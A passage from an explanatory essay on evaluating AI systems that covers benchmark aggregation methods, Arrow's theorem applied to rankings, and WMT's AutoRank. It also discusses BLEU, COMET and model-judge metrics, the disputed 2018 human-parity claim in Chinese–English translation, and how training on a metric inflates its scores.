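Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools all training runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. They also recommend the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human level, with no credit for exceeding it. If each agent in the table had four identical runs per game, the interquartile mean would be 2.15 for A and 1.0 for B. A still scores higher because Game 3 supplies a third of the runs and the trimming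 removes only the top quarter. In a suite of 55 games, the trimming would discard every run from a single game with such extreme scores. The optimality gap is 0.30 for A and 0.03 for B, so B does better on this measure, where lower is better.

Training the same algorithm twice can, by chance, give quite different scores, and most researchers had the resources for only 3 to 10 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on a suite of 26 games and found substantial uncertainty in the median even with 50 runs. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results was probably better. They therefore want researchers to publish a range with every aggregate, computed by repeatedly drawing runs at random within each game, with replacement, and recalculating the aggregate each time.

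The interquartile mean needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. But it isn't neutral, because it discards the worst quarter of results, which a hospital evaluating translations would want to count. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of well-known algorithms on the 55 games changed with the aggregate used, and they regard the best choice as an open question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean to summarize agents' scores on modified versions of Atari games. It averages over each game's modifications first so that games with more versions don't count for more.

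### Treating tasks as voters

Evaluators can avoid the problem of units by using only each system's rank on each task. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, describe ordinary averaging as following "unspoken utilitarian principles", because a large gain on one task can offset losses on others. They propose to rank the systems with rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

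That theory comes with a famous obstacle. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. No rule that turns rankings on separate tasks into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these:

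- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Benchmarks that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against the others across all tasks, break the condition that the order of A and B should depend only on how those two perform. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models rank in the order A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A and B each win 10 comparisons and tie for first place. A fourth model, D, is then added. It ranks below B on all nine tasks but below A on only six, so B now has 19 wins and A has 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, an error that doesn't affect the order.) B now leads, although A and B perform exactly as before.

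Adding a model to a ranking of real models can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 models on high-school world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but fell below it when they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

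Arrow's theorem doesn't say how large such effects are, and it doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two quantities. Diversity measures how much the tasks disagree. For n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

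It is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when their disagreements cancel out, leaving every model with the same total.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. For benchmarks based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt keep the top fifth of the models and search for the set of weaker models whose addition most reorders those top models. For benchmarks based on average scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Replacing half of them halves the expected gap between any two models on that task but keeps their order the same. Sensitivity for these benchmarks therefore measures, in effect, how far the overall ranking moves when the tasks' weights change.

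They report the change both as the share of pairs of models that swap places and as the largest move by any one model, where 1 means a move from one end of the ranking to the other. Three of the seven benchmarks that average scores show the range:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

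OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions, while the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests, are more alike. For benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by swapped pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move. For the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt also split the image benchmark ImageNet into 20 random parts and treated each as a task. The ranking hardly changed, as expected when all the tasks measure the same thing.

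The OpenLLM figures are a worst case found by deliberate search, and the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers. I hesitate to call such a change irrelevant, since it nearly deletes the task.

With at least half of every task's answers intact, 13% of pairs still swapped order and one model moved about 45 places out of 99. The objection therefore weakens the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

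*Beyond Arrow* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues use pairwise majority, under which model A beats model B if more metrics rank A above B than B above A. Adding a third model can't change that result, but the results can form a circle. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. The paper proves that circles can't occur under conditions such as having an odd number of metrics that are all "single-peaked". Metrics are single-peaked if the models can be placed on one line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has a single best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.

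Across many choices of models and metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found a consistent majority ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 81% with one metric each for accuracy, speed and brevity. But the accuracy metrics are near-duplicates that differ in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so combining three of them gives consistent rankings but covers only one aspect of performance. Giving each metric one vote is also a choice of weights. Four of the six metrics in the study measure accuracy, so if all six are included, those four can determine the majority ranking regardless of the other two.

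### A new entrant in the translation competition

Organisers of the annual WMT machine translation competition combine metrics in a way that keeps the size of each difference. The method, AutoRank, appears in Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs it uses five metrics, two of which are language models acting as judges. Each system's score x on a metric becomes

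z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile),

where the median, the best score and the 25th percentile all come from the systems entered for that language pair. AutoRank averages z over the metrics with equal weights, then stretches the results so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

Stopping the scale at the 25th percentile keeps a few terrible systems from stretching it. The top of the scale is a single system's score, so one exceptional system can still stretch it. Suppose four systems compete on two metrics, and higher is better on both.

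| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average z, four entrants | Average z after E enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| B | 74 | 55 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| C | 70 | 45 | −0.225 | −0.10 |
| D | 70 | 45 | −0.225 | −0.10 |
| E | 90 | 44 | – | 0.35 |

With four entrants, the divisor is 10 on both metrics (80 − 70 and 55 − 45). A's 6-point lead on metric 1 counts for 0.6 and B's 5-point lead on metric 2 counts for 0.5, so A wins. The medians don't affect this comparison because the formula subtracts the same median from both systems.

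Then E enters with 90 on metric 1 and 44 on metric 2. The 25th percentiles stay at 70 and 45, but the divisor on metric 1 rises to 20. A's 6 points now count for only 0.3, while B's 5 points still count for 0.5, so B overtakes A, and E finishes third. On the final scale, A goes from 1.0 to 1.7 and B from 1.2 to 1.0, although neither system's translations changed.

With around 40 systems, one new system will usually move the percentiles very little, but an exceptional score on one metric can still shrink that metric's weight for the other systems. A system trained to score well on a metric could cause this. The reversal can't happen with a single metric, and the organisers used only one for Bhojpuri and Maasai. A fixed divisor would also prevent it, but the organisers would then have to decide how many points on one metric are worth a point on another.

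Equal weights also count much of the same evidence more than once, because the trained metrics often correlate strongly with each other. This matters less for the leading systems, since human ratings replace AutoRank in their official results. But Kocmi and colleagues used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating, and for the other systems the AutoRank result is final.

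### Reporting a profile instead

Evaluators can avoid these problems by publishing the separate scores without combining them. Adding a new system then can't change how two others compare, and readers can see that a system is weak in Somali even if it is strong in Spanish. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar approach for Atari, a curve that shows the share of runs above each possible score. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm is better under any aggregate that rewards higher scores, but with many games the curves usually cross.

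Comparing task by task is stricter still, because one system counts as better only if it does no worse on every task. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of ten unrelated tasks, one of them would lead on all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average. Real tasks are correlated, so this happens more often in practice, but each added task gives the weaker system another chance to lead on at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that a comparison across all computable environments can never rank one agent above another, because an agent that does better than another in one environment must do worse in some other.

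Someone who must pick one system can sometimes shorten the list without weighting the scores. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other by pairwise majority or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, they found a consistent ranking on 40 and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full list, though the user would still have to choose within it.

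Suppose a hospital has two bids for its discharge notes. Vendor P makes a clinically impactful error in 2% of Spanish notes and 30% of Somali notes, and vendor Q in 5% and 15%. The hospital can't choose between them from the profile alone. If every such error counts the same, P causes fewer errors when the hospital has more than five Spanish notes for each Somali one, and Q causes fewer below that ratio. The hospital can look up its ratio, which the makers of a general benchmark could not have known. It might also decide that no group of patients should face a 30% error rate, and hire Q whatever the ratio.

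## Translation: comparing automatic scores with human judgement

A hospital that compares two vendors by their error rates needs somebody to find the errors. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automatic metrics and trust them to the extent that their scores match human judgements. How closely they match depends partly on the metric and partly on who the human judges are and what evaluators show them.

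Translation is hard to score automatically because most sentences have many good translations. If a sentence contains five phrases and a translator could word each of them in three ways, the sentence has 3⁵ = 243 good translations, but most test sets contain only one of them.

To validate a metric, researchers ask people to rate translations from many systems, run the metric on the same translations and compare the results. They can compare average scores for whole systems, or scores for single segments (sentences or paragraphs). Metrics usually match human ratings more closely for whole systems, because errors on single segments partly cancel out in the average.

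The choice of statistic also matters. Suppose people give five systems 83, 82, 81, 80 and 20 points, and a metric gives them 30, 31, 32, 33 and 10. The correlation is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, yet the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order. The correlation is high almost entirely because both give the worst system a much lower score. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric and the people rank the same system higher, is only 4 out of 10.

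### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002, and it became the standard metric for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't score well by repeating "the". The score is

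BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is the brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, B is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r.

Suppose the reference is the 13-word sentence "do not take this medicine with alcohol because it can damage your liver". The output "it can damage your liver" has perfect precision for every n, but it has only 5 words, so its brevity penalty and score are both 0.20. Two longer outputs, each of 12 words, compare as follows.

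| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do take this medicine with alcohol because it can damage your liver | 12/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| avoid alcohol while on this medicine because it can damage your liver | 9/12 | 6/11 | 4/10 | 3/9 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The first output reverses the instruction but scores almost twice as high as the correct second output. A freer translation, "this drug and alcohol together may harm your liver", has no three consecutive words in common with the reference, so it scores 0 unless the software adjusts for zero counts.

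Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets. A program adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the four precisions, so one unlucky paraphrase matters little as long as all the systems paraphrase about equally often. A system or human translator that translates freely will still tend to score lower than one that stays close to the references' wording.

Developers adopted BLEU because it was cheap and repeatable enough for them to test a change to a system the same day. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) report BLEU scores for 25 versions of a Microsoft system but human ratings for only three. They also call comparison with reference translations nearly useless for judging translations of human or near-human quality, and did not use BLEU to support their main claim of human parity.

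In IBM's own early tests, BLEU correlated with human judges at 0.96 or more, but the tests covered only five sets of translations, two by people and three by the much weaker machines of the time. A quality gap that wide makes a high correlation easy to get, as in the example with one terrible system.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) later estimated how large a difference in BLEU has to be before people notice it, using WMT competition data on 14 language pairs (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). On the usual scale of 0 to 100, a gap of 0.87 points between two systems gave 80% confidence that the gap was statistically significant, meaning that BLEU would probably favour the same system on another sample of texts. The gap had to be 3.0 points for 80% confidence that people's ratings also differed significantly. Researchers have commonly treated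 0.5 points as enough, and most of the changes that Microsoft's team tried moved BLEU by less than 1.5.

### Learned metrics and model judges

BLEU treats "harm" and "damage" as different words, but a learned metric can account for their similar meanings. COMET-22, for example, converts the source text, the translation and the reference into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and uses these to predict the rating a person would give. Its training data consisted mainly of ratings that people gave in the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. Related metrics don't use a reference translation.

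A general language model can judge translations without such training. Evaluators give it the source and the translation, describe the rating scale and ask for a score.

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters of all these kinds with human judgements. For whole systems, they used a version of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for how certain each preference is. For segments, they took pairs of translations of the same text and measured how often the rater ordered or tied them as people did. The two columns are on different scales.

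| Metric | What it uses | Whole systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF, like BLEU but with runs of letters | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that ignores the source | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that ignores the translation | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

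The metric in the last row doesn't use the translation, so it can't tell systems apart, and its score of 0.509 is about what guessing would give. By comparison, the model judges picked the better system well. On single segments, though, GPT-4.1 did no better than a control without access to the source text. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge to shortlist translation vendors, but not to decide which translated discharge notes are safe to send. Both judges are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

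BLEU's lead over COMET-22 was surprising because trained metrics had done better in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the organisers had chosen difficult texts, used paragraphs instead of sentences, and added languages in which translation quality varied widely. They could not determine which of these mattered. Part of the gap came from translation systems that had used metrics of this kind in training. Without those systems, COMET-22 rises to 0.770, level with BLEU.

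The quality of the human reference translations also matters. In five language pairs, people rated the reference above every system, but in three they ranked it well below the top. BLEU's agreement with human ratings was 0.15 lower in those three pairs. The agreement of GPT-4.1, which judged translations without a reference, was only 0.03 lower, and several smaller model judges agreed with people more in those three pairs than in the other five. With so few language pairs, other differences between the two groups could explain part of this.

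### Microsoft's claim of human parity

People's ratings are the standard in all these comparisons, but a 2018 dispute shows how much they depend on the way evaluators collect them. Hassan and colleagues announced that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a machine's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations of the same texts.

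Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best-rated version of Microsoft's system averaged 69.0 and a new human translation averaged 68.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human reference from the 2017 competition averaged 62.1, about the same as the best machine system from that year.

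Each system received at least 1,827 ratings, enough to detect a difference between Microsoft's system and a version of Google Translate's output that people had corrected, which averaged 67.3. This limits the objection that "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equality because a small enough study will find no difference between almost any two systems. The stronger objections concern what the workers saw, who they were and where the sentences came from.

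### Changing the context, the raters and the source texts

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed the same human and machine translations side by side to professional translators with at least three years' experience. Some raters had the Chinese source and chose the translation that expressed its meaning better (adequacy). Others saw only the two English texts and chose the better English (fluency). Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles, which were all originally written in Chinese and averaged about eight sentences.

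| Question | Unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Article | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

Only the first row reproduces Microsoft's tie. Professionals could not separate the two translations when they judged the meaning of isolated sentences, so replacing the crowd workers did not by itself break the tie. Some errors were visible only in whole articles. In one six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, one beginning with "Twitter". Microsoft also missed the difference in fluency, because its workers had rated only accuracy of meaning.

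Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the source texts in Microsoft's test set. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally in English. The competition's organisers had paid to have them translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the texts first written in Chinese had a vocabulary 13% more varied than the translated ones, on a standard measure.

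Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked Microsoft's output, Google's output and the human translation for 49 documents, with the neighbouring sentences in view. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. On texts originally in Chinese, the human translation rated 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On texts originally in English, Microsoft's rated 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

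They then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found that, for sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation significantly higher than the machine translation. This result is the most damaging to the parity claim because it comes from the original raters and protocol.

The judges' expertise also affected the results. On the Chinese originals, the professionals put the human translation ahead by 2.25 to 1.20. The researchers' gap was smaller, at 1.32 to 0.94, and not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 against the researchers' 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, however, and there were only two professionals.

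The "professional" translation was weak in places. It included the phrase "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and Toral and colleagues suspect that an inexperienced translator either wrote it or lightly corrected a machine's draft. Matching this translation therefore does not show that a machine translates as well as a good translator.

Both changes bring the test closer to the goal, whichever side benefits, because readers read whole articles and people who need Chinese news translated need it from Chinese originals. A supporter of the original claim could still object that these critics chose their protocol for its power to separate people from machines. Läubli and colleagues say they assumed human translation was still better and were testing which protocols could detect it, and on that assumption no result could have counted as parity.

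The choice of references also caused problems in other evaluations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference at WMT 2018. The organisers warned against interpreting this as parity, and their raters had complained of badly formed references. At WMT 2019, raters of German–English translations compared each one with a human reference instead of the German source. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that a second human translation could have lost points there just for differing from the first, which would have made it easier for the machine to match the human score.

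### Marking errors before scoring

The WMT organisers have since adopted several of these recommendations. In 2025 they used only texts originally written in the source language, showed raters whole documents, and recruited professional translators or linguists for many language pairs. They also no longer relied on a slider alone (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

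Raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for 14 of 16 language pairs. In ESA, the rater highlights each error in the translation, labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Highlighting the errors first gives raters the same kind of evidence to work from, when they might otherwise score by general impression.

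Raters scored the other two pairs with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater again marks each error and its severity, but also assigns it to a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then computes the score, generally subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, with some variation by category. A paragraph with one major and two minor errors would typically score −7.

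MQM leaves less to the rater's judgement and shows developers what kind of mistake to fix. It also sets in advance how many small errors equal a serious one. Under the general weights, a dropped "not" in a warning about alcohol counts as much as five minor grammar errors. An ESA rater can score the segment with the missing "not" near 0, although another rater may not.

Both protocols count errors in a translation and give no credit for especially good passages. A translation researcher therefore reexamined 40 of the English–Serbian documents and also marked passages that were unusually idiomatic. GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of its words in such passages, at 5.7%, compared with 4.2% for the human translator. But errors covered almost 10% of GemTrans's words. Literary texts received the highest official scores of any text type, and Kocmi and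 colleagues suspect that this is partly because an error count doesn't measure the author's voice or the reader's enjoyment.

### How far raters agree

In 2025 every rater for a language pair scored the same control set, so the organisers could calculate how strongly any two raters' scores correlated. The table shows the average correlation for each language pair with more than one ESA rater, and the range of average scores among the translations that people rated.

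| Language pair | Raters | Agreement | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 1–79 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 2–95 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 11–88 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 80–90 |
| English–Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 42–94 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 0.53 | 32–83 |
| English–Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 53–79 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 56–83 |
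| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 0.35 | 80–93 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 68–89 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 71–88 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 1–10 |

Higher agreement here doesn't mean that the raters were more skilled. The Chinese and Japanese raters were professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating machine translation, while the Arabic and Bhojpuri raters came from a paid online crowd. The last column probably explains much of the difference. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and raters gave these translations scores near 0. Raters can agree that a translation is in the wrong variety of a language much more easily than they can agree on which of two good translations deserves 85 and which deserves 80.

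English–Ukrainian does not fit the pattern, and it raises a different doubt, about whether its two raters had time to read the source and the translation carefully. They spent about 0.3 seconds per source word, compared with a full second in Italian, but their agreement was still 0.64. Across all the languages, Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

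Unclear instructions can also lower agreement. The organisers had asked for Serbian in Cyrillic script, but some systems used the Latin alphabet, which Serbian speakers read equally well. Some raters marked every word of these translations as an error, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. The raters disagreed about how much the script should count, which evaluators could have settled in advance.

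### Human translations in the 2025 competition

The organisers had human translations for 15 language pairs. In 6 of these, the human translation was in the top group, meaning that no other translation was significantly better. For English–Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 points, while the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77.6. For English–Russian, the human translation scored 70.5 against Gemini's 83.4 and finished around tenth. Gemini matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs.

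This is better evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, since raters saw whole documents and no source text was itself a translation. But the quality of the human translations varied. A different sponsor paid for each language pair, several agencies did the work, and the translations did not get the editing given to a published book or a sworn translation. Raters may also simply prefer the machines' style. When the researcher rescored the 40 Serbian documents, the human translation rose from sixth place to roughly level with the second- and third-placed systems, though Gemini stayed clearly ahead.

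For English–Maasai, the human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and Gemini's scored 9.8. Under a purely statistical definition, a result like this could count as parity or better. But agreement between raters was only 0.17, so it is unclear whether nearly all the translations were unusable or the ratings themselves were unusable.

### When metrics agree with raters as well as raters do

A metric's agreement with human raters means something different when the raters agree little with each other. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Proietti, Perrella and Navigli treated human raters as if they were metrics and compared both with the same set of human ratings. The best metrics often agreed with those ratings at least as well as the other raters did.

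A metric can agree with human raters as well as they agree with each other and still be far from perfect. Suppose each rating is the sum of a judgement that all raters share and that rater's own noise. If two raters correlate at 0.23, as in English–Chinese, each correlates with the shared judgement at √0.23, or about 0.48. A metric that also correlates with the shared judgement at 0.48 will correlate with a rater at 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, the same as another rater does. A perfect metric, one that matched the shared judgement exactly, would correlate with a rater at 0.48, about twice the correlation between raters, because it adds no noise.

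A metric can correlate with the shared human judgement as well as a single rater does and still be poor. Averaging the scores of ten such raters raises the correlation to 0.87, because their individual noise largely cancels out. Running the metric ten times doesn't improve the result if it makes the same mistakes each time.

Metrics make consistent mistakes. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that a human rater had scored below 10, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. For Egyptian Arabic, a second human rater scored 98% and the best metric 84%. The figures were 86% and 74% for Serbian, and 78% and 67% for Bhojpuri. The organisers' own metrics had also missed these failures, so systems that wrote in the wrong language or script reached the human evaluation.

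A correlation study can therefore show that a metric ranks particular systems much as particular raters would, on particular texts. That agreement can change a lot when the systems and texts change, as COMET-22's results in 2025 show. Agreement with raters also doesn't show that they measured the right thing. In the London trial of cancer booklets, for example, readers showed no better understanding of the translation that assessors had marked higher.

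### Using metrics to save ratings

Evaluators can also use a metric to get more out of a small number of human ratings, without letting it replace them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method for this. Suppose people rate translations by systems A and B for 200 texts, and a metric scores both systems on those texts and on 10,000 others. The estimated lead of A over B is

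H + λ × (M₂ − M₁),

where H is A's average lead in the human ratings, M₁ is its lead according to the metric on the same 200 texts, and M₂ is its lead according to the metric on the other 10,000. The number λ controls how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose A leads by 2 points in the human ratings, and by 5 points in the metric on the rated texts but only 4 on the rest. The 200 rated texts apparently favoured A slightly. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.5. If the metric always gives A 3 points too many, that bias appears in both M₁ and M₂ and cancels out.

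The share of human ratings this saves depends on the correlation, across texts, between A's lead in the human ratings and its lead in the metric's scores. When unrated texts far outnumber rated ones, that share is about the square of the correlation. With no correlation, the metric saves no ratings. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of them for the same precision, and −0.6 saves just as much because λ can be negative.

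The method assumes that the rated texts are a random sample of all the texts, but evaluators often have reason not to sample at random. In 2025, the WMT organisers sent raters only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, to avoid paying for ratings of near-identical translations. A correction calculated on those texts may not hold for the other half.

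## Translation: what happens when systems are trained on the metric

Automatic metrics can be run millions of times, so developers use them to build translation systems as well as to compare them. They use a metric to filter training data, to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, or to select among several drafts of the same translation. Scores on that metric then rise, and scores on similar metrics may too, even if the translations improve much less. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for building and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics.

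### Choosing among 20 translations

In their main experiment, Pombal and colleagues left the translation model unchanged. The model, Tower-v2-7B, has 7 billion parameters and normally writes one translation by taking the most probable next piece of text at every step. They instead had it draw 20 different translations at random. A metric scored each candidate as if the other candidates were reference translations, and the candidate with the highest average score became the output. This procedure, called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, needs no human reference.

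The table gives their results from English to Chinese. chrF and BLEU are overlap metrics, and the other three are learned.

| Output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no selection | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| Best of 20 according to COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| Best of 20 according to BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

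Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point and lowered chrF by about three and a half points. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when one ordinary system leads another by one COMET point, people prefer the leader more than 90% of the time. They think that figure is too high when COMET was also used for selection.

Good paraphrases also lower chrF, so its fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations selected in this way with learned metrics. The selected translations may therefore be better than the originals, though by less than their COMET scores indicate.

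To see how much COMET was inflated, Pombal and colleagues also tested an improvement that didn't involve COMET, switching from the small model to a 70-billion-parameter version of it. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the texts. When they kept the small model and selected with COMET, the two metrics moved in the same direction on only about 63%, and on roughly a third of the texts COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

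A similar distortion appeared in the 2024 WMT competition. The large Tower model, which used COMET to select its outputs, ranked first in every language pair on the automatic metrics but not in the human ratings.

Interference was milder when a metric only filtered the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three learned metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But BLEU, which wasn't used for filtering, also rose with all three filters, from 21.7 to between 23.1 and 26.2. So filtering probably helped, but the metrics couldn't show which filter helped most.

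### Why a second metric is a weak check

Researchers often recommend using one metric to build a system and another to evaluate it. This works if the two metrics make unrelated errors. But most learned metrics use similar networks and are trained on similar human ratings, so they tend to make some of the same errors.

Suppose a COMET score is the sum of three independent parts: the translation's true quality, an error that COMET shares with BLEURT, and an error of its own. BLEURT's score is the sum of the same quality, the same shared error and a separate error of its own. If all these parts vary equally, a translation that COMET scores 3 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in each part. BLEURT will score it about 2 points above average, so checking the improvement with BLEURT makes it look twice as large as it is. In this example the two metrics correlate at 0.67.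 Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between the real COMET and BLEURT on individual translations.

The check partly worked for translation from English to Chinese, since BLEURT fell slightly when COMET was used for selection. But xCOMET rose, and all the learned metrics agreed in the other three language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested. The problem also affected model judges. From Chinese to English, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

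Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that needs no human ratings. Evaluators score translations from a system that did not use COMET with COMET and several other metrics, then fit a statistical model that predicts the COMET score from the other scores. For the system that did use COMET, they replace the COMET score with the model's prediction from its other scores. This prediction is roughly what COMET would normally give to translations with those scores.

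The correction helped only a little in the main test, which compared the large Tower model with its 2024 competitors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human raters, the corrected scores reached 0.828, the same as uncorrected COMET. Against only the strongest competitors, the correction raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685. A variant that used only metrics that use a reference translation, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866 on the full comparison. That was the best of 18 versions, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

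The gain is modest partly because selection with COMET also inflates the metrics that MintAdjust predicts from. Evaluators must also know which metric a developer used, so a hospital comparing translation vendors by COMET score would have to ask each vendor and trust the answer.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT in the 2025 competition

The 2025 WMT competition provided a larger case, though without experimental control. Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy for short) is a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. Its training included reinforcement learning with rewards from both XCOMET-XXL (a learned metric) and GEMBA (a set of instructions for a model judge). AutoRank, the competition's automatic ranking, included a smaller version of XCOMET, and its two model judges used GEMBA.

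Kocmi and colleagues had warned in their preliminary ranking that some systems were optimised for the metrics in AutoRank. They included model judges partly to limit the resulting bias, but noted that developers might have used such judges in training too.

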